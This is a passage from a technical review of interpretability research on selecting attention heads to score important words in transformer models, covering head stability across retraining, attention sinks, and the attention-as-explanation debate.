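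The comparison with human marks is a real test, and the fixed choice did better in seven of the ten pairs of dataset and model. Most of the gaps are small. On average, the fixed choice's area under the curve was about 0.01 higher for BERT and 0.03 higher for DistilBERT. Mylonas and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The largest gap was on the cancer abstracts with DistilBERT, 0.607 against 0.525. The fixed choice's figures there are the same as those for the average of all heads and layers, so the search presumably chose that average.

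Selection noise probably explains part of the loss. The RFT of a single text is a rough guide, and its errors largely cancel in a sum over many texts. But a classifier may also use words that people wouldn't mark, like "results" in the earlier example, in which case a search by RFT favours heads that rank those words first.

The fixed choice is interesting for another reason, which is that it uses no human marks at all. It still matched them better than the average of all heads and layers in nine of the ten pairs, by up to 0.10, and tied in the tenth. Someone without labelled words could therefore use RFT on a batch of texts to pick a combination. (This doesn't show that one head would be enough, because the winning combination may average over several.)

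Chrysostomou and Aletras also choose separately for each text, but they choose among six scoring methods instead of heads. On all four of their datasets, the words they selected were more comprehensive than those from any fixed method. As with RFT, this is partly because they choose by nearly the same measure. Their sufficiency results are more informative because they did not choose by sufficiency. On that measure, choosing for each text was significantly better in 18 of 24 comparisons with a fixed method. Choosing this way can therefore make scores more faithful, but they did not test agreement with human marks.

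*Attention-Seeker* (2024) finds the key phrases of a document. It repeats Kang and Shin's observation that different texts activate different attention maps, and adapts its use of the maps to each text without labelled data. It consistently outperformed SAMRank, an earlier attention-based method, and had the best results on three of four datasets. This fits the idea that the useful heads vary with the text, but the comparison is between whole methods and doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to each text.

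### A map of all the heads in one model

Unlike Bujel and colleagues, Treviso and colleagues published the results of every head, in their work on translation errors. Their model, XLM-RoBERTa Large, has 24 layers of 16 heads, and they trained it to rate whole translations. They then scored the words by received attention in each of the 384 heads. They judged the heads by AUC, here the probability that a wrongly translated word scores higher than a correct one. The table shows results for translations from Romanian into English, with layers numbered from 0:

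| Layer | All heads averaged | Worst head | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 17 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 19 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 23 (last) | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Most heads were nearly useless for this task, where guessing gives 0.50. Only 21 of the 384 reached 0.70, and all 21 were in layers 17 to 19. A head picked at random would probably have failed, but within layer 19 even the worst head was clearly better than guessing. Knowing the right layer isn't always enough, though, because layer 18 contains a head at 0.45. The last layer was close to chance, which is another reason not to use it as a default.

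Head 3 of layer 18 was the best head for translations from both Romanian (AUC 0.79) and Estonian (AUC 0.71). This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the model was trained on both language pairs and both have English as the target language.

The best head depended more on which side of the translation was being scored. The task also includes finding the words in the original sentence that the translation got wrong, and for these, head 0 of layer 18 was best in both language pairs. On the Romanian words, head 0 reached 0.74 and head 3 reached 0.66, but on the English words head 3 was better, at 0.79 compared with 0.75.

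Treviso and colleagues also list the best heads of two other models, after scaling the attention by the length of the value vectors. In a version of XLM-RoBERTa with extra training on human ratings of translations, the best heads were in layer 23 for Romanian and layer 21 for Estonian. In RemBERT, the best single head was in layer 22 for Romanian and layer 23 for Estonian. But they do not report how the Romanian heads perform on Estonian in these two models, so the loss from using the wrong head may be tiny. In the XLM-RoBERTa model, the two leading heads for the English side of Estonian translations were only about half a point apart.

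The best head could also depend on how an error is defined. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of word labels for translation errors. The older kind, which Treviso and colleagues used to choose their heads, marks every word that an editor changed when correcting the translation. For a new test set, annotators highlighted only the words that explained their rating of the translation. On the same Romanian-to-English translations, the older labels mark 22% of the words and the new ones 13%.

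One of those translations reads "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". For the new labels, most annotators highlighted "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". The older labels mark the entire sentence as wrong because the editor moved the date to the front. A head that attends to mistranslated words would do well on the new labels and badly on the old ones.

### Evidence at the front and at the back

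All of these studies score words or phrases. Other research examines which heads influence a model's answer, so it is only indirectly relevant to the single-head method. A head can attend to the right words without affecting the answer much, and a head that strongly affects the answer may not attend to those words.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how the position of evidence affects which heads matter. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, strings of 200 Bs and Cs followed by 50 As. The model then had to continue with "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how much the model's preference between the two words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, then searched for a small group of heads that accounted for the shift. Setting the group's outputs to zero should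 remove the shift, and replacing them with its outputs from a run with the other number of Bs should recreate it.

| Order of the letters | Heads selected | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 91% |
| Bs last | 12 | 66% |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% |
| Random | about 7 | 87% |

When the Bs came first, the search selected one head, head 2 of layer 10, which is not among the twelve it selected when the Bs came last. In five other models, the search also found one or two heads when the Bs came first and five to twelve when they came last.

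The search allowed at most twelve, and the group still fell short of the 85% target, so the full number may well be higher. Except for the random order, each result is also based on a single pair of prompts.

The selected heads can change between inputs even when the heads selected on one input would work almost as well on the other. Li and colleagues took the twelve heads selected on prompts with the Bs last and tried them on prompts with the Bs first. Swapping their outputs recreated the shift with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The single head selected on the Bs-first prompts, which was not among the twelve, scored 0.97. That head scored only 0.13 on the Bs-last prompts, but swapping the output of one head changes much less in the model than swapping the outputs of twelve.

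Changing the answer words also changed which heads were selected. The overlap with the original groups (shared heads divided by all heads in either group) was only 0.24 when the model had to choose between "cat" and "dog", and 0.61 for "yes" and "no".

For word scoring, this is a reason to check whether a head works equally well across the whole text. If most hedges in the development data come early in the sentence, the chosen head might miss late ones. Computing MAP separately for sentences with the marked word in the first half and in the second half would show this without new labels.

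### Do retrieval heads stay the same?

Some heads in language models, called retrieval heads, attend to the word in the prompt that the model is about to copy. Researchers disagree about how fixed these heads are. *DySCO* (2026) describes them as a universal set that usually makes up less than 5% of a model's heads. It builds on a related set, selected on realistic questions, because those heads also work well in other subject areas.

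Changing the criterion, however, can change most of the set. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) looks for heads that control how much attention Llama-3.2-3B gives to its context, and only 5 of the top 20 are also among the top 20 retrieval heads. *Sentinel* (2025) trains a simple model on attention to decide which parts of a long prompt to keep. Of the 14 heads with the highest positive weights in that model, 5 are among the top 14 retrieval heads. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the top 15 heads for retrieving within a language and the top 15 for moving between languages have only 2 in common. Random sets would share less than one head on average in each case, so these overlaps are small but greater than chance.

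*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searches for heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt, using tasks built around different relations. The resulting sets of heads differ, but they repeatedly include a common core that also works on the other relations. Two different lists of heads can therefore have much of their function in common.

The active heads also change while a model writes a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a random string in a long document and had models repeat it. They counted a head as active if it attended most to the token that the model wrote next. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at some point, but only about 13 at a time. The overlap between the active sets for consecutive tokens was 0.28, measured as above. The overlap with a fixed list of the 20 most frequent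 retrieval heads was 0.35, and with a list of 100 it fell to 0.12.

A fixed list of 100 heads contained about 95% of the active heads, judging by the overlap that Lin, Li and colleagues report, though they conclude that even a longer fixed list misses most of them. The measured overlap was only 0.124, but the list is so much longer than the active set that the overlap would be only 0.13 if all 13 active heads were on it. By the same arithmetic, eight or nine of the 13 were on the list of 20. The active heads do change from token to token, but nearly all of them come from the same tenth of the model's heads, at least on this task.

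They also tested how much the changes matter in practice by having models answer HotpotQA questions using only the passages that five heads attended to most. With Llama-3.1-8B, 45.6% of answers were exactly right when a small predictor picked the heads at each step, 39.8% with five fixed heads and 27.2% with random ones. Fixed heads therefore gave about two thirds of the predictor's gain over random heads. With Llama-3.2-3B, fixed heads did better than the predictor's choices, at 42.8% to 38.4%, and in the other three models the two methods were within two points.

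Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, found that much of the change happens at particular tokens. They ranked heads by how strongly each attends to a single position in the prompt, added up over the whole answer. This ranking had an average correlation of 0.58 with one based only on the last token of the prompt, and 0.77 with one based on the first token of the answer.

On programming tasks, the first token was a poor guide, with a correlation of 0.41, because answers open with about five formatting tokens. At the first token with real content, the correlation was back to 0.77. Go and Park conclude that the leading heads stay much the same from one content word to the next and differ mainly at punctuation, articles and other formatting.

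In the same study, a fixed list of heads was closer to the heads that mattered during the answer than those chosen by an existing method that adapts to each prompt. This was true in ten of twelve kinds of task, because the adaptive method relied on attention from before the answer began. As with RFT on single texts, making a new choice for each input can do worse than a fixed choice if it is based on a poor signal.

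The received-attention score averages the rows of all tokens, including commas and articles. If heads behave differently at such tokens, leaving those tokens' rows out of the average might give better scores and a different best head. This would be easy to test on development data. However, Go and Park's evidence comes from models that write from left to right, and they did not compare word scores with human marks.

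## What happens to the chosen head when the model is retrained

The comparisons so far kept the model fixed, but people also retrain their models, for example when they collect more labelled sentences. Whether the old head is still the right one then depends mostly on where the new training starts. If it starts from random weights, the old head's number is useless. If it starts from the same pretrained model, the number still refers to a version of the same head, though that head may no longer be the best one.

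### Why head numbers are arbitrary

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, write the attention part of a layer as a sum of its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. Programs store the query weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix with a block for each head, and do the same for the keys, the values and the output matrix W^O. If we swap blocks 4 and 7 in all four matrices, the model gives the same output for every text, but the old head 4 is now head 7. We have to swap the blocks in all four, because if we swapped only the queries, each of the two heads would compare its queries with the other's keys, and the model would compute something else.

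The twelve heads in a layer of RoBERTa-base can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. Across twelve layers, that gives about 10¹⁰⁴ versions of the model that behave identically and differ only in how their heads are numbered. Training is equally likely to produce any of these orders, because the random starting weights of all heads in a layer come from the same distribution. Even if every training run produced an excellent error-finding head in layer 9, it would be head 4 in only one run out of twelve on average.

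*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) directly compares the heads selected in separate training runs of video-generation models. Two runs of a 760-million-parameter model had five selected heads in common, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. All five were in the first layer, where both runs had many selected heads. Within that layer, the overlap in head numbers was no greater than expected by chance.

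Comparing separately trained models therefore requires matching their heads by what they do. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, did this for five versions of BERT that started from different random weights. For each layer, they correlated the outputs of every head in one model with those of every head in another, then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Blending the two models' weights lost less performance when they first reordered one model's heads, along with other parts of its network, to match the other's. Separately trained models therefore seem to have partly matching heads, although reordering the other parts may explain some of the gain.

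### Matching heads across 1,210 models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how good such matches are. They trained small language models that write from left to right, in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and two training algorithms, with and without the small network that normally follows the heads. They trained each of these 50 times from different random weights. The other two were GPT-2-small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, under each training algorithm. They trained these five times each.

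To find the stability of one head, they take these steps:

1. Run a prompt through the head's model and through a second model of the same configuration. Write the head's attention matrix as one long list of numbers, do the same for a head in the same layer of the second model, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists: their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they have no weight in the same places.
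2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the second model, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with every other trained model of the same configuration, and average the results.

For N models this gives

S_h = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_n max_h′ s(h, h′)

where s(h, h′) is the average similarity from step 2 and h′ runs over the heads in the same layer of model n. Suppose a head has similarities of 0.41, 0.85 and 0.38 with the three heads in a second model's layer, and its best match in a third model is 0.61. Its stability is then (0.85 + 0.61)/2 = 0.73. The head numbers play no part in this, because step 3 searches the whole layer.

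In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the end. In every eight- or twelve-layer configuration, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised stability only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, but heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

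The heads useful for scoring words may well be in the unstable part of the model. In Treviso and colleagues' model, all the heads that were good at finding translation errors were between 75% and 83% of the way through. Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to affect the model more, though the correlations were small and noisy.

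Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop occurs because short prompts make even unrelated heads look alike. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same in every head, and the next few rows have little room to differ. For example, if one head has every token attend only to itself and another spreads each token's attention evenly, their cosine similarity is √(H/n), where n is the number of tokens and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This similarity falls from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50, although neither head's behavior changes.

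The choice of training algorithm had a large effect. AdamW is a variant of the common Adam algorithm that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. It made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, and in all models without the small networks, while the models predicted text about as well as before. This fits another pattern in the data, which is that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (In a model with two layers, a correlation over layers can only be 1 or −1, so those eight configurations add little.)

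Two heads can score words differently even when stability is high. Suppose both place 0.90 of every token's attention on the first token, and one places the remaining 0.10 on "may" while the other places it on "rain". Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but they rank different words first once we drop the first token, as we do when scoring words. Matching heads by their received-attention scores for actual words would be better.

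The perfect stability of layer 1 may also be partly due to how easy its heads are to match between models. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads do, so nearly any early or late head will have a close match in another model.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) reports more similarity among 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds. Their attention weights were similar once a learned mapping had aligned the models, and mostly stayed similar after further training on a task. But the similarity appears only after alignment, so it doesn't make head numbers comparable across versions.

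### Similar timing, different layers

One can also look for a head with a known function in each model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs each of four sizes of the language model Pythia. The measure is the average weight that tokens place on the one before them:

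R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{i≥2} A_{i,i−1}

Such heads appeared in all four model sizes at almost the same time, around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over training. That head's location was much less regular. In the smallest model (14 million parameters), it was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

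In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same split for a function closer to word scoring. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "She liked the marinated lamb". In the same nine runs of the smallest model, the strongest such head was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise. The largest changes always came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Some of these heads may be the same ones that Trott found, because the word that settles the meaning in these sentences always comes right before the ambiguous one.

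A function that is useful for predicting text will probably reappear in a new training run, at a similar point in training and a roughly similar depth. The head's exact layer can change, and its number within the layer is a matter of chance. Heads that find grammatical errors or hedges may be less consistent across runs than heads that attend to the previous token, which is a very simple function that helps with almost any text.

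### Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model

Word scoring usually avoids much of this problem because it starts from a pretrained model, such as RoBERTa-base, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on sentence labels. Every run therefore starts with the same heads in the same order. The runs differ in the random starting weights of the classification layer on top, the order of the training sentences, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

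A head usually keeps much of its function after fine-tuning. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) scored the heads of several language models by how much they copy from the prompt. The scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its further-trained versions, but below 0.1 between different model families. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), one type of model kept all its retrieval heads through a further stage of pretraining, but the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7. A new head may therefore score higher than the chosen one even if the chosen one works as well as before.

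Heads in the last layers are the most likely to change. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the last two layers on all tasks but one. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) found that the roles of heads shifted in the last four layers of BERT but hardly changed in the first eight. *DeformAr* (2025) repeated the measurement for models that label names in text. Many heads in layers 9 to 11 of the English model had a before-and-after similarity below 0.8, but fewer did in the Arabic model.

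These studies compare a fine-tuned model with its starting point, but the choice of head depends on how two fine-tuned models compare with each other. A head might have a similarity of 0.8 with its original after each of two fine-tuning runs. If the runs changed it in unrelated ways, the two versions have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the runs changed it in opposite ways, the similarity can be as low as 0.28.

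Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained BERT on nine language tasks, five times each with different starting weights for the classification layer. In each run, they estimated how strongly each head affected the model's error, then removed the least important heads step by step for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They used Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how well the five runs agreed on the surviving heads. Kappa was only 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. If half of the heads survive in every run, two runs agree on 58% to 66% of the heads, compared with 50% by chance.

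The low agreement between runs may overstate the problem for the single-head method. Prasanna and colleagues attribute it to most heads having low importance, so that they could be removed with about equal success. Which of these heads survive is then nearly arbitrary, and is weak evidence about the best head. On most tasks, some heads survived in all five runs. Importance to the output is also a different property from agreement with human marks. In the same study, fine-tuning hardly changed the kinds of attention pattern in BERT, and the received-attention score depends only on the attention pattern.

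Other studies compare word scores from different runs without looking at single heads. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained model 200 times for each dataset, using RoBERTa-base for English. They kept models that were about equally accurate and texts on which all of these models agreed. They scored the words by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's output back through all its layers to the words. They measured stability as the correlation between one model's scores for a text and the average scores of the other models.

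When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", the scores were almost identical across models. When a random word replaced "James", stability for that class fell to about 0.7, because no particular word marked it. Scores were also more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion, whose vocabularies differ less, though the texts in the two tasks also differed in length and possibly in language. By analogy, scores for hedges should be more stable between runs than scores for learners' errors, because hedges come from a small set of words.

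Loncour and colleagues trained for one pass over the data. Bujel and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size but trained for 20 passes and kept the best version, so their runs may have differed more from one another.

The other results are mixed. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that a different random start had a limited effect on word scores, though the effect was larger for longer sentences. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that models that made the same predictions and differed only in their initial weights could rank the words of a text differently. *SEAT* (2022) compared attention weights directly and found some very large differences between seeds on film reviews and hate speech.

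None of these studies checked whether the same head had the highest MAP in each of several fine-tuning runs. Bujel and colleagues don't report this for their five seeds either. Most likely, a head in an early or middle layer that leads by a wide margin usually stays near the top, while heads with nearly equal MAP and heads in the last layers often change rank.

### Choosing again after retraining

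The safest rule is to repeat the selection, including the threshold search, after every retraining. This takes little work because the labelled development sentences already exist. If the new model was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the old head is also worth measuring, and worth keeping if its score is within the margin of error of the new best head's.

Without labelled words, one can use unlabelled texts to find the head in the new model whose word scores best match the old head's. This is step 3 of the stability measure, with word scores in place of attention matrices. This method cannot show whether the match is good enough for the task, and it will probably work worst for middle-layer heads when the two models had different random starts.

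An average over seeds can hide a change of head. Suppose five fine-tuning runs give these (invented) results on test data:

| Run | Head chosen in this run | MAP | MAP of the head chosen in run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 9, head 4 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | layer 9, head 4 | 47 | 47 |
| 3 | layer 10, head 1 | 49 | 46 |
| 4 | layer 9, head 4 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | layer 7, head 11 | 48 | 35 |

Over runs 2 to 5, choosing the head again each time gives an average of 47.5, which measures how well the selection procedure works. Keeping the first head gives 43.5, which measures how well that particular head carries over. Most of the difference comes from run 5, where the old head lost 13 points. The switch in run 3 gained only 3 points and may be selection noise. Resampling the development sentences within a single run would test this. If the chosen head changes as often there as it does between runs,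 retraining is not the main cause of the changes.

A paper should therefore report the chosen head and its MAP for every seed, along with the average and spread across seeds. It should also report the MAP of the first run's head in the other runs. The median of all the heads is a better baseline than one random head, which may be unrepresentative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of heads from a Pythia model with a billion parameters raised its score on a copying test from 4% to 36%, but the average score after removing each of eight other random sets was 8%.

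## Why heads differ and why attention can miss what the model uses

Training a transformer does not assign a job to any particular head. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single error, and the heads in a layer develop differently because they start from different random weights. A head scores words well when it happens to give more attention to the marked words, and the classifier may or may not depend on that head.

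### Heads do different work

Some heads in BERT track grammatical relations. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on the model, describes heads that attend to the objects of verbs more than word position alone would explain, and one head that identifies what a pronoun refers to about as well as a rule-based program. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that no single head covers several grammatical relations. A small classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on the attention maps of all heads together attached 77% of words to the right parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. BERT had learned this structure from text without grammatical labels.

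GPT2-small, which generates text from left to right, has heads of other kinds. Wang and colleagues identified several classes using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses these classes. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

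These functions lead to very different received-attention scores:

| What the head does | Words that score high |
|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | Almost none; nearly every word scores 1/n |
| Attends to an earlier copy of the same word | Words that occur more than once |
| Attends from objects to their verbs | Verbs that have an object |
| Attends to the word to be copied | Names, numbers and other answers |

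The first row follows from counting. In a perfect previous-token head, each token gets all the attention of the token after it, so its column sum is 1 and its score is 1/n. The first token also attends to itself, so it scores 2/n, and the last token scores 0 because no token follows it. The head may be essential to the model, but its scores are useless for finding important words because nearly all of them are equal.

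In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show how much heads can differ on one text. They gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. Head 4 of layer 19 put high weight on the three distances in the report (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two heads from other layers attended to seemingly unrelated passages.

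A head can also match the human marks for the wrong reason. If main verbs attend to their auxiliary verbs in some head, "may" scores high in "It may rain", but so does "has" in "It has rained". On CoNLL 2010 this head could have a high MAP without responding to uncertainty at all, because MAP skips sentences that contain no hedge, and the mistake would show up only in F1.

### A position holds information from many words

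In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured how much of each word remains at its own position as a text passes through BERT. For each position, they computed how strongly its vector responds to a small change in each input word, then divided each response by the total. The median share of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another word had a larger share.

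The last layer's vector still holds information about the original word. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the word's 10.7% share is about six times an even share, and much of the rest came from close neighbours. A simple linear map could recover the original word from the vector 93% of the time.

This mixing can shift a token score to the wrong word. If the position of "rain" carries the uncertainty of "may" by layer 8, a head in layer 9 can pick up that uncertainty by attending to "rain". The classifier then gets the information it needs, but the score highlights "rain" instead of "may", the word a person would mark. How often this happens probably varies by task. In Treviso and colleagues' model, the heads that were good at finding translation errors were all in the last third of the layers, so late heads can still point to the right words.

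### Attention sinks

Much of a head's surplus attention weight goes to attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that get an extreme amount of attention but carry little information. In LLaMA and similar models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. In BERT and RoBERTa, [CLS] and [SEP] are typical sinks.

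The survey also gives a formal test, in which a token is a sink if its column sum is more than τ times the average. One study set τ to 1,000. The average column sum is always 1 and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens, so with this setting no token can qualify in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. For single sentences, τ has to be much smaller.

Dropping special tokens from the scores solves only part of the problem, because sinks also form on ordinary tokens. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that when the input has no start token, a sink still forms at the first position within two layers. The first word of a text can therefore get a high score just for being first. In BERT's deepest layers, much of the attention goes to full stops and commas, and dropping [CLS] and [SEP] leaves these in the ranking.

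Sinks usually have short value vectors and so add little to a head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found this in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma models, but also found that these vectors pointed slightly away from the value vectors of other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that shapes what a model writes. If so, some of the attention on a sink matters to the model, though it still doesn't help anyone find a hedge or a grammatical error.

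### Redundant heads

A head can find the right words and still matter little, because other heads do the same work. GPT2-small has backup name movers, which take over copying the name when researchers disable the main name movers. Yamagiwa and colleagues found signs of this backup arrangement in the weights, without running any text. Head 10 of layer 8 helps steer the model away from the repeated name. It writes in directions that overlap strongly with those that a name mover in layer 9 and two backups in layer 10 use to form their queries. The backups therefore seem able to use the same signal as the main name mover.

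Heads can also hide each other's effect without any backup mechanism. Suppose two heads both read "may", and each adds 3 to a classifier's raw score for "uncertain", which would otherwise be −1. The logistic function turns the raw score into a probability:

| Heads working | Raw score | Probability of "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0.99 |
| Either one alone | 2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | −1 | 0.27 |

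Disabling one head lowers the probability by only 0.11, so testing heads one at a time would make both heads look minor, although together they decide the answer. Even if the chosen head has little effect on its own, its scores may still correctly identify the words the classifier uses. Deleting those words is a fairer test because it removes them from every head at once.

### Different weights, same output

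The output of a head does not always determine its attention weights. Take a head whose value vectors have only one entry, with values of 0 for "It", 2 for "may" and 1 for "rain". Three different rows of attention weights give the same output:

| | on "It" (0) | on "may" (2) | on "rain" (1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| First alternative | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
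| Second alternative | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The first alternative ranks "may" highest and the second ranks "rain" highest, but the rest of the model receives the same number. Adding 0.1 × (1, 1, −2) to the original weights or subtracting it from them gives the two alternatives. The entries of this change sum to zero, so the weights still add up to 1. The output stays the same because 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

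Brunner and colleagues prove that such changes exist whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. Value vectors in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have 64 entries, so the proof covers texts of 66 tokens or more. Few sentences are that long, so the problem is minor when labelling words in single sentences but more serious for whole documents.

They also propose a remedy, effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, all three rows have the same effective attention: 0 on "It", 0.48 on "may" and 0.24 on "rain". These weights add up to 0.72 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, on texts of up to 128 tokens, effective attention removed the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a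 version whose weights still add up to 1.

The proof may overstate the problem because it allows any weights that add up to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only alternatives that the head could produce from its own queries and keys, which can rule out many of them. Suppose the queries and keys in the example are also single numbers. The original weights on "may" and "rain" are equal while the weight on "It" differs, which is possible only if "may" and "rain" have the same key. Every query then gives those two words equal weight, so the head could not produce either alternative with these keys.

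### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first debated these questions for older networks with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and pass information from word to word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

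Neither held consistently. The table shows the average agreement between rankings by attention and by gradients, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The last column is for a simpler network in which each word's vector contains no information from its neighbours. Cells with two figures give one for each class.

| Task | BiLSTM | No information from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
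| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights at random and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01, which they often found. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the alternative weights highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. For patients whom the model classed as diabetic, however, a few telling words decided the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

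Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower bar. They asked only whether the weights identify which inputs to the attention layer matter, ignoring how those inputs relate to the original words. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the final classification step again. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. (Removing a random sentence changed it less often.)

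They then removed inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's decision changed. Sixteen of the models mix information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In all 16, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both papers therefore suggest that mixing is a large part of why attention can miss what the model uses.

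Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had given the search too much freedom. Jain and Wallace picked new weights for each text separately and cut them off from the part of the network that computes them, so they never showed that a real model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of LSTM:

1. They fixed all weights at an equal value. F1 barely fell on news topics (0.964 to 0.960), so attention could explain little there, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes.
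2. They retrained the model from eight random starts. For texts without diabetes, the weights varied widely from run to run, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.
3. They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation, to check whether the weights are useful outside the network that learned them.
4. They trained a whole second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible.

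The fourth test partly supported Jain and Wallace. Such models existed on all four remaining datasets with no real loss of F1, although their weights were less extreme than the ones found text by text. In the third test, weights from such a model usually did poorly:

| Source of the simple model's weights | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
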